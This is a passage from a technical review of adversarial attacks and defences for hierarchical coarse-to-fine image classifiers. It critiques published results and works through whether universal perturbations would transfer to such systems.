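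A CIFAR-100 image can have up to 95 targets, or 19,000 gradient steps at 200 steps per target. The researchers therefore used only 1,000 test images for that dataset.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an ordinarily trained flat network still chose the right category for 79.7% of CIFAR-10 images after the untargeted attack, but for 0% after the attack on the category.

Even this attack's measured success rate may understate the danger, because the researchers count only images that the network assigns to the exact target class. They leave out images that end up in a different class outside the original coarse class. *A Non-Targeted Attack Approach for the Coarse Misclassification Problem* (Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia, 2023) describes an attack on the coarse label that doesn't require choosing a target class.

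The weaker test can also make a harmful defence look useful. Ma and colleagues trained a network with an added penalty for putting probability outside the correct category. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the penalty raised coarse accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.1% to 87.4% under the standard untargeted attack, but lowered it from 77.4% to 22.3% under the attack on the category.

### Do separate networks help?

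To defend against these errors, Ma and colleagues divide the task between one coarse network and a fine network for each category, and train each one separately on perturbed images. They then multiply the probabilities:

P(fine label) = P(category) × P(fine label within the category)

When the coarse and fine probabilities are multiplied, the most likely label can fall outside the most likely category. Suppose the coarse network gives "bird" a probability of 0.55 and "vehicle" 0.45. If the bird network gives "bunting" and "jay" 0.5 each, both end up with 0.275. If the vehicle network gives "truck" 0.9, "truck" ends up with 0.405 and becomes the final label, whereas sending the image only to the bird network would have produced a bird label. An attacker can therefore move the final label into another category by changing the fine networks' outputs.

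The table shows the share of images for which the attack on the category failed at a budget of 8/255. The 25-class dataset is a subset of CIFAR-100 with five categories, and TRADES is the stronger form of adversarial training from the earlier comparison of defences.

| Dataset | Training | Flat network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 72.0% | 79.5% |
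| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 25 classes | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 25 classes | Adversarial | 42.2% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 25 classes | TRADES | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | Ordinary | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | Adversarial | 24.0% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | TRADES | 28.8% | 28.9% |

Almost all of the protection comes from adversarial training. Dividing the task between ordinary networks gave the coarse label almost no protection on any of the three datasets.

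Combined with adversarial training, the division clearly helps on the two smaller datasets. Ma and colleagues also call the gains on the full CIFAR-100 significant, but these are 0.4 and 0.1 percentage points, or four images and one image out of 1,000. The separate networks were also less accurate on clean images. With adversarial training, they scored 48.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.6% for the flat network, and were four to five points behind on the smaller datasets.

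Differences in size also complicate the comparison. The flat network has more parameters than the separate networks on CIFAR-10 but fewer on the 25-class dataset, although Ma and colleagues say it has more on both smaller datasets. The 25-class system uses six networks of 4.9 million parameters each, or 29.4 million in total, while the flat network has 25.6 million. The largest gains in the table therefore come from a system slightly larger than the flat network.

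Ma and colleagues also attacked the coarse network alone, on the full CIFAR-100. With adversarial training, this attack left 30.0% of images in the right category, while the attack on the whole system left 24.4%. They conclude that attacking the coarse network is weaker. This may be because the system multiplies probabilities, so an attacker who ignores the fine networks gives up one way of changing the answer. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the coarse attack took 20 steps per target and the other took 200. For ordinarily trained networks, the coarse attack was stronger, leaving 0% of images in the right category compared with 3.3% for the attack on the whole system.

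### Networks with a second output

Another option, which needs fewer parameters, is to add coarse outputs to an existing network and train it on both kinds of label. Alkhouri and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 network of about 1.2 million parameters, adding only 384 for three coarse categories. They used targeted projected gradient descent to estimate the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the fine label and the smallest that causes an error in the coarse label. The table gives the average sizes for two groupings of the classes, one by meaning and one by their order in the class list.

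| Grouping | Outputs | Any change of fine label | Coarse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals; plane and ship; car and truck | Fine only | 0.149 | 0.216 |
| Animals; plane and ship; car and truck | Fine and coarse | 0.192 | 0.396 |
| Order of the class list | Fine only | 0.149 | 0.171 |
| Order of the class list | Fine and coarse | 0.207 | 0.241 |

For the network with only fine outputs, every coarse error is also a fine one, so a coarse error can't take less perturbation than a fine one. In the table, the gap is 45% with meaningful groups and 15% with arbitrary ones. Ordinary training evidently puts some similar classes near one another, even though it doesn't use any information about which classes belong together.

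The second output appears to widen the gap to a factor of two, but part of this comes from how success is defined. For a network with two outputs, Alkhouri and colleagues count a coarse error only if the fine label falls outside the original category and the coarse output is also wrong. The attacker has to fool two outputs instead of one, so the required perturbation would grow even if the network were no more robust. Causing any fine error doesn't require fooling the coarse output, and the perturbation needed for that still rose from 0.149 to 0.192 on CIFAR-10, so the extra training seems to have had some real effect there. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the corresponding figure fell in two of the four groupings they tried.

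Their theorem has a related gap. According to the theorem, the smallest perturbation that causes a coarse error is, on average, at least as large for the network with two outputs as for the other network. The proof relies on the second output adding conditions to the attacker's problem, which can't make the smallest solution smaller. This would be enough if both networks had the same fine scores, but the researchers train them separately with different losses, so the scores differ and the conclusion doesn't follow.

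*Nested Learning For Multi-Granular Tasks* (2020) reports a similar benefit from a network with coarse, middle and fine outputs nested inside it. The attacker had to add more than twice as much noise as for a standard network to reach the same error rate, although the design wasn't meant as a defence. Jeanneret (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, used a larger label tree, iNaturalist-H, and combined adversarial training with a curriculum that introduces the levels of the tree gradually. This raised robustness by 1.85% and reduced the severity of errors by 0.17 on average, which are modest gains for a method designed for hierarchies.

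### Attacking the relevance maps of each stage

Heidarizadeh and colleagues join this line of work to explainable attacks. Atia, who co-wrote the 2021 attack on coarse-to-fine classifiers, is one of the authors. Their system is of the first kind, with separate VGG-16 networks in sequence. The coarse network chooses among the eight categories, which together contain 393 ImageNet classes, or about 49 per category. The attack computes a separate perturbation for each of 1,000 test images and has two versions:

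- The coarse attack tries to change the broad category.
- The fine attack tries to change the narrow label while the broad category stays the same.

The attack works on maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Its loss combines the ℓ1 norms of the positive and negative relevance of two competing classes. This is meant to take relevance away from features that support the current label and strengthen those that support a rival. The coarse attack uses maps from the coarse network, and the fine attack uses maps from the fine classifier for the image's category.

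The table compares the results at a budget of 10 with those of DeepFool. Relative size is the perturbation's ℓ2 norm divided by the image's ℓ2 norm.

| Goal | LRP attack, fooling rate | LRP attack, relative size | DeepFool, fooling rate | DeepFool, relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the coarse label | 87.1% | 0.0294 | 100% | 0.0045 |
| Change only the fine label | 98.7% | 0.0127 | 100% | 0.0020 |

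DeepFool did better on both measures for both goals. The LRP perturbations were more than six times as large, yet the coarse attack failed on 129 of the 1,000 images.

Those failures can't account for the difference in size. Changing every value by 10 would give a relative size of about 0.078 for an average ImageNet photograph. Even if all 129 failed perturbations were that large and counted towards the average, the successful ones would still average about 0.022, nearly five times DeepFool's figure.

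With both attacks, changing the coarse label took a perturbation 2.3 times as large as changing the fine label. Because the two methods choose their steps so differently, this ratio probably depends more on the networks than on the attacks. Coarse errors were also harder to cause on CIFAR-10. The fine stage is therefore usually the weaker one, and it limits the robustness of the whole system.

The hierarchy gave little protection in absolute terms. DeepFool's average perturbation for the fine stage was 0.0020 of the image's norm, almost the same as the 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a single-stage ImageNet classifier. For the coarse stage, it was less than 0.005.

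The condition on the coarse label matters more for the LRP attack than for DeepFool. The LRP attack's fine perturbations have a size of 0.0127, nearly three times that of the perturbations DeepFool needed to change the coarse label. They are large enough to cross a typical coarse boundary, so the 98.7% success rate means that most of them pointed in directions that did not cross one. This is the attack's best result because it requires some control over the direction of the perturbation as well as sufficient size.

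### Clearer explanations at no cost?

Heidarizadeh and colleagues claim that their attack explains the classifier's behaviour more clearly without making the perturbations easier to see. Their perturbations, with a relative size of 0.03, may well be invisible to most people, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called universal perturbations with a relative size of 0.04 almost imperceptible. But the claim about visibility is weaker when the comparison is with DeepFool, whose perturbations are about a sixth of the size. The increase could still be acceptable for a better explanation, since an attack designed to explain something needn't be the smallest possible.

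It is harder to judge whether the explanation is better, because neither the fooling rate nor the norm measures its clarity or accuracy. The LRP rule in question also gives maps that barely depend on the class, as Sixt and colleagues showed. This is a particular problem in a two-stage system, where the researcher wants to know why the coarse network chose "bird" and why the fine classifier then chose "bunting". Maps that mostly trace the outline of the bird would explain neither choice.

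Two further problems appear in the formulas as printed. Both are inferences from the formulas, not findings that the paper reports.

The first is the constant loss described earlier. Under the printed rules, every map adds up to 1, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. What its success means therefore depends on how the code differs from those rules. If the code starts from the class's score instead of 1, this is an ordinary attack on the scores, carried out indirectly through the maps.

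Each layer might also pass on slightly less relevance than it receives, because many implementations add a small number to the rule's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If a neuron's total positive input is 0.5 and the added number is 0.01, the neuron passes on 98% of its relevance. With the same reduction at each of VGG-16's 16 weighted layers, about 73% of the total relevance would remain. If the perturbation doubled all these inputs, about 85% would remain. The attack could then lower or raise its loss by changing how active the neurons are, without moving relevance from one feature to another.

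Anyone with the code could tell these cases apart by adding up the maps of both classes before and after the attack. If the totals match the scores, that would suggest the first case, and if they drift below 1, the second. They could also rerun the attack with a plain difference of scores as the loss, keeping the step size and budget the same. If the new perturbations changed the maps in the same way, attacking LRP would have added nothing to the explanation.

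The second problem is that the printed algorithm checks for success against the true label, so an image that the network already misclassifies counts as fooled. Suppose the coarse network were wrong about 100 of the 1,000 clean images. Those images would account for 100 of the 871 successes, and the attack would have fooled the network on 771 of the other 900, or 85.7%. They would also lower the average perturbation size, because they need no perturbation. This problem doesn't arise if the researchers tested only images that the networks classified correctly. Otherwise, the LRP attack is somewhat weaker than it appears in the table, and its disadvantage against DeepFool is somewhat larger.

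## Would universal perturbations carry over to hierarchical classifiers?

A single fixed pattern would probably change the final label of most images in a hierarchical classifier, mainly by changing the broad category. Changing only the narrow label looks much harder. Both statements are inferences, because no published work up to October 2026 appears to test a universal perturbation on a classifier that goes from broad categories to narrow ones. The known attacks on such classifiers, including those from Atia's group, compute a new perturbation for every image. *Fooling the Big Picture in Classification Tasks* (Alkhouri, Atia and Mikhael, 2022) mentions universal attacks in a list of attack types but studies only attacks on individual images.

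### Networks with several exits

The closest experiment is in *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020), which ran the original universal algorithm on multi-exit networks. These networks have extra classifiers, called exits, on their hidden layers, and they stop at the first exit that is confident enough, so easy images need fewer layers. Every exit chooses from the same classes, so the network decides in stages but has no broad category for a perturbation to change. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the last column showing a per-image attack adapted to several exits.

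| Network | No perturbation | Universal perturbation | Per-image perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89% | 68% | 10% |
| ResNet-56 | 87% | 44% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 87% | 60% | 3% |

Accuracy fell by 21 to 43 points, so the fooling rates were at least that high. Images still exited the networks about as early as before, so many exited early with a wrong label. A fixed pattern can evidently fool a network with several decision points, though it did far less damage here than per-image perturbations. The budget was 0.03 on the 0–1 pixel scale, somewhat below the usual 10/255. It isn't clear whether the exits gave any protection without a comparison to the same attack on single-exit versions of these networks.

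### Two rates instead of one

In a hierarchical classifier, the final label can change in two ways that never overlap:

P(final label changes) = P(coarse label changes) + P(coarse label stays and fine label changes)

Let c be the share of images whose coarse label changes, and f the share of the remaining images whose fine label changes. The right side is then c + (1 − c)f. The formula assumes that each narrow class belongs to one category and that the coarse label determines which fine classifier receives the image. The table shows four invented cases.

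| c | f | Final labels changed | Fine-only errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 98% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 90.5% | 85.5% |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same fooling rate, but nearly all the errors in the top row change the category, while nearly all those in the bottom row stay within it. A single fooling rate for the whole system can't distinguish the two cases. The table also shows why the attacker's two goals conflict. Fine-only errors can't exceed 1 − c, so every image that changes category is a failure for an attacker who wants to keep the category the same.

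The rate f is a fine classifier's fooling rate only on images that kept their coarse label, and these may be unusually resistant. Zhang and colleagues found that different universal perturbations for VGG16 fail on largely the same images. Suppose a perturbation fools the coarse network on 80% of images and would fool the fine networks on 80% if every image reached the right network. Then 96% of final labels would change if the two kinds of resistance were unrelated, but only 80% would change if the same 20% of images resisted both.

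### The coarse stage

A coarse network is itself a single-stage classifier with a short list of classes, so the earlier results should apply to it. Because any change in the coarse label changes the final one, a pattern that fools the coarse network on 80% of images changes at least 80% of the final labels. The attacker doesn't need access to the fine networks. This guarantee doesn't hold for the design of Ma and colleagues, which multiplies coarse and fine probabilities, so the final label can fall outside the category that the coarse network ranks highest.

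Some evidence suggests that broad categories don't prevent universal perturbations. Park and colleagues' targeted universal perturbations worked on a ResNet-18 with ten broad groups, which was effectively a coarse stage. Heidarizadeh and colleagues' coarse network is a VGG-16, and current universal attacks fool the 1,000-class version of that architecture on more than 90% of images.

The usual universal budget of 4% may be less effective against a coarse network, though. It is about nine times the size of the average perturbation that DeepFool needed to change the coarse label in Heidarizadeh and colleagues' system. It was 15 times the size of DeepFool's perturbations for CaffeNet and 21 times for GoogLeNet. To match CaffeNet's ratio, an attacker on the coarse network would need a budget of nearly 7%. The ratio is only a rough guide, since the original algorithm fooled CaffeNet slightly more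 often than GoogLeNet at the 4% budget despite CaffeNet's lower ratio.

Collapse into a dominant label would also limit the attack. If all images ended up in one of eight equally common categories, the coarse fooling rate would be 87.5%, because the images already in that category would stay there. The final fooling rate could be higher, since the same perturbation may also fool that category's fine classifier. If it flipped the fine labels of 80% of the images that stayed, it would change 87.5% + 10% = 97.5% of the final labels.

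### Does a short list of classes help?

A network with few classes might be harder to fool, since it has fewer boundaries to cross. The joint-attack paper by Ning and colleagues allows a rough check, because they also ran two ordinary universal attacks on networks for three image collections, with the same ℓ2 budget of 2,000 throughout. The collections were ImageNet, Intel Image Classification, which has six classes, and a set of chest X-rays with two.

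| Network and attack | 1,000 classes | 6 classes | 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, original algorithm | 77.6% | 51.5% | 75.8% |
| ResNet18, GAP | 79.9% | 50.8% | 84.0% |
| DenseNet121, original algorithm | 78.4% | 46.8% | 75.2% |
| DenseNet121, GAP | 77.0% | 53.1% | 79.2% |

The number of classes doesn't predict the fooling rate. In all four rows, the rate falls sharply from 1,000 classes to six and rises again at two. The collapse limit can't explain the dip, because that limit would be 83.3% with six equally common classes. Accuracy on clean images doesn't explain it either, since ResNet18 was right on 90.1% of the Intel images and 87.8% of the X-rays, yet the original algorithm's fooling rates on the two collections differ by 24 points.

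The X-ray fooling rates need careful interpretation because there are only two classes. A perturbation that only moves images from "normal" to "pneumonia" can't have a fooling rate above the share of images the network first labelled "normal", and the same limit applies in reverse. A rate of 75.8% therefore means that either the network gave at least three quarters of the clean images the same label or the perturbation moved labels in both directions. If most images are in one class, a perturbation can reach a high fooling rate just by pushing every image into the rarer one.

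The three datasets differ in many ways besides the number of classes, including what the images show and how similar the classes look, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of classes. The comparison does show that fewer classes don't always make a classifier harder to fool. For a coarse network with eight categories, fooling rates near 50% and near 80% would both be consistent with these results.

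### Where would the errors land?

Ma and colleagues found that per-image attacks often produce a wrong label in the correct category. Alkhouri, Atia and Mikhael found something similar on Fashion-MNIST, whose ten kinds of clothing they grouped into tops, trousers, shoes, dresses and bags. An ordinary per-image attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, but the coarse label was still right for 56% of images. Their attack on the coarse label reduced that figure to 4%, with perturbations about twice as large.

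A universal perturbation with a strong dominant label would behave differently, because it sends images to the same class even when that class is unlike the correct one. The next table shows what would happen if a flat classifier with grouped labels put every image in one class. It assumes that the classes are equally common and that the classifier labels the clean images correctly.

| Hierarchy | Dominant class | Coarse label changes | Only fine label changes | No change |
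|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six animals and four vehicles | frog | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, six animals and four vehicles | truck | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 categories of five classes | any | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Eight categories of 49 classes | any | 87.5% | 12.2% | 0.3% |

With many categories, almost all errors land in a different category. On CIFAR-100, only 4% of the errors would stay in the correct category, compared with 37% for Ma and colleagues' per-image attack. With two categories, the result depends on which class dominates. The "frog" row resembles a real perturbation by Ye and colleagues, which sent nearly every CIFAR-10 image to "frog". Grouping the classes into animals and vehicles would have given that perturbation a coarse fooling rate of only about 40%, less than half its ordinary fooling rate.

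The prediction is less certain for the original algorithm because its collapse was much weaker, and most images could have received labels inside or outside their categories. Sorting the predicted labels from an existing universal attack on ImageNet into categories would show how many stayed inside.

### Changing only the fine label

For a fine-only attack, one pattern v has to leave the coarse network's answers alone and fool every fine network on its own images. An attacker could look for it by solving

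max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σ [ L(Fⁱ(x + v), y) − λ L(C(x + v), i) ]

Here i is the coarse label of the clean image x, y is its fine label, L is the classification loss, and λ sets how strongly the attacker protects the coarse label.

The geometry leaves some room for such a pattern. DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.20% of the image's norm for the fine label and 0.45% for the coarse one. If the boundaries were flat and at these average distances, a pattern with 4% of the image's norm would reach the fine boundary if 5% of its length pointed toward it. The pattern would not reach the coarse boundary if less than 11% of its length pointed toward that one. For a linear coarse network with eight categories, the boundary normals span only seven dimensions, so an attacker could remove those directions from the pattern and lose little. In a deep network, the normals differ between images and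 the boundaries curve, so there may be far more directions to avoid.

The fine networks are a separate difficulty. Each one learns different classes from different photographs, and the pattern has to fool all of them. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), the paper that introduced GAP, gives a way to attack several networks at once by minimising a weighted sum of their losses:

λ₁ × loss for network 1 + … + λₘ × loss for network m

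In a hierarchy, each image would count only towards the loss of its own fine network.

The perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one ImageNet network fooled other networks on 52% of images on average. Suppose a perturbation made for the bird network fools it on 80% of birds and fools each of the other seven fine networks on 52% of its images. The average across the eight networks is 55.5%. If 30% of images also change category, and the fine networks are fooled as often on these as on the rest, fine-only errors make up 39% of all images.

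That figure could be too high or too low. The networks in the 2017 test shared their classes and training photographs, so they had more in common than a bird network and a vehicle network would. But the attacker in that test used one network at a time, while an attacker with the joint loss can use all eight. The fine networks may also be more alike, despite their different classes, if they started from the same pretrained weights.

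Hong and colleagues have indirect evidence on the effect of different classes. They developed a per-image attack that delays a multi-exit network's decision and also lowers its accuracy. When they computed the perturbations on a network trained on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network fell from 88% to 83%. It fell to 81% when they used a substitute trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images. With full access to the network, the attack lowered accuracy to 13%, so most of the attack's weakening came from switching networks rather than from the different classes.

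### A similar attack on images with several labels

The closest working example of a fine-only universal attack comes from multi-label classifiers, which decide separately whether each label applies to a picture. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, look for one pattern that switches chosen labels while leaving the others alone. They maximise

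Σ Hₖ(u) − γ Σ R_q(u)

where u is the pattern, Hₖ is the classification loss for a chosen label k, and R_q is a penalty that applies when another label q changes. The largest change to any pixel value was 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, or about 13 on the 0–255 scale.

On NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs, a pattern aimed at a single label switched that label in 98.9% of the images that contained it. In the successfully attacked images, 6.2% of the other labels also changed. Giving the protective term more weight reduced that share to 4.4% but lowered the success rate to 93.1%. If a coarse label were as easy to protect as the average label in this test, an attack meant to change only the fine label would also change the coarse label in only about one of every 16 successfully attacked images.

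A coarse label is probably harder to protect. "Road" and "person" usually refer to different things in a picture, but "bird" and "bunting" refer to the same animal, and the features that support one support the other. An attack can remove "person" without putting another label in its place, but in a fine classifier, "jay" or another kind of bird has to outscore "bunting" while "bird" still outscores every other category. Zhang and colleagues' class-discriminative perturbations, which had to move images from one class to another, lowered accuracy on the protected classes by 10 to 20 points.

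These selective patterns transferred inconsistently between models. On NUS-WIDE, Mahmood and Elhamifar found that a single-label pattern computed for one classifier succeeded on 90.1% of images when tested on another, but the success rate in the reverse direction was 24.6%. On MS-COCO, the rates in the two directions were 34.6% and 64.4%. An attacker without access to the real hierarchical system could therefore expect very uneven results from a fine-only pattern.

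### When both stages share a network

A universal perturbation should carry over more easily if the coarse and fine outputs use the same hidden layers, because a pattern that disturbs those layers on most images, as the singular-vector attack does, reaches both outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) cites work in which an attack on one task of a shared network affected its other tasks.

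The same connection makes a fine-only attack harder, though not impossible, because a disturbance meant for the fine output also reaches the coarse one. The two-output CIFAR-10 network described earlier needed 384 extra parameters for three coarse categories, which suggests that each coarse score is computed from 128 hidden features. The differences between the three scores depend on only two directions in that 128-dimensional space. A change in any of the other 126 would leave the coarse label unchanged but could still alter the fine one. It is still unclear whether a fixed pattern of pixels can produce such a change for most photographs.

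The two outputs can contradict each other, which may also help the defender. A system could check for contradictions and reject the image if it finds one, so an attacker would have to make the wrong answers agree.

### One map for each stage

The explainable attacks carry over less easily because a hierarchical classifier makes more than one decision that needs explaining. With separate networks, "bird" has a map from the coarse network and "bunting" has a map from the fine network for birds. A change in the fine map doesn't show which stage made the error. The perturbation may have changed the bird network's response, or it may have changed the coarse label so that a different fine network produced the map. The coarse label shows whether the image went to the wrong fine network, and if so, the coarse map is the one to examine.

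Suppose a perturbed image of a bunting goes to the vehicle network, which labels it "truck". The map for "truck" can differ from the original map for "bunting" because the image, the class and the network have all changed. To separate these effects, a researcher could also run the perturbed image through the bird network. If the bird network's map for "bunting" is still close to the original, most of the difference comes from the switch to the vehicle network.

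A universal version of the 2025 attack on relevance maps would have the same problem. Its coarse form could average the loss over many images because all the maps come from one network, but its fine form would have to combine maps from eight networks.

Hiding the attack would be harder too. In the joint attack, Ning and colleagues minimise

max(L_label, δ) + λ L_map

L_label falls as the attack on the label succeeds, and L_map measures how much the map changes. Once L_label drops below the threshold δ, training concentrates on preserving the map. A hierarchical version would need an L_map term for each stage. The universal attack only partly preserved even a single map. If it kept the coarse and fine maps each acceptable on 70% of images, and the two were independent, both would be acceptable on only 49%.

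An attack that changes the category also has no natural target for the fine map. If the category changes from bird to vehicle, the clean image's fine map comes from the bird network and the perturbed image's map comes from the vehicle network, which never learned to find birds. An attack that changes only the fine label avoids this problem because the same two networks process both images.

Reading the pattern as an explanation may carry over best. Park and colleagues found bird-like shapes in perturbations for their ten broad groups. A targeted pattern for a fine network could be more specific, because the network only has to tell one kind of bird from another. The pattern for "jay" might show what separates jays from buntings and leave out what all birds have in common.

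### One perturbation for each category

An attacker could also compute a separate pattern for each broad category. For a fine-only attack on birds, the pattern would then have to fool only the bird network and leave the coarse label "bird" in place. Let sᵢ be the share of images in category i and rᵢ(v) the success rate of pattern v on them. Then

max over v of Σ sᵢ rᵢ(v) ≤ Σ sᵢ max over vᵢ of rᵢ(vᵢ)

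The best set of category patterns is therefore at least as successful as the best single pattern.

Using a separate perturbation for each broad category could reduce accuracy much more than using one for all images. Hong and colleagues computed universal versions of their slowdown attack for three multi-exit networks. On CIFAR-10, one perturbation for all images cut accuracy by 20 to 26 points, while a separate one for each class cut it by 53 to 57. The gain for broad categories would probably be smaller, because each contains many classes. The evidence is also indirect, because the attack was designed to delay decisions and the errors were a side effect.

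A single attack might be able to produce all eight patterns. *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (2020) trains one generator to produce a universal perturbation for each of several tasks. The tasks share the first part of the generator, and each has its own final part. In a hierarchy, each fine network could be treated as a task.

The drawback is that the attacker has to know the category before choosing a pattern. The attacker could find it by running the coarse network on each clean image. This would give the right pattern even for images that the coarse network misclassifies, because its predicted label determines which fine network runs next. But the attacker would then need a copy of the coarse network, or a good substitute, for as long as the attack runs. In a fixed setting, such as a camera that photographs only vehicles, the attacker could skip this step.

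Adding the eight patterns together to get one for all images probably wouldn't work. When Mahmood and Elhamifar added patterns for individual labels on the OpenImages collection, the success rate fell from 97.6% for one label to 29.6% for two and 6.3% for three. Their test was stricter than a hierarchical attack would be, because all the chosen labels had to change in the same image, whereas only the bird network has to mislabel a bird. They kept the success rate near 95% for combinations of up to 20 labels by training each pattern to work while random mixtures of the others were present.
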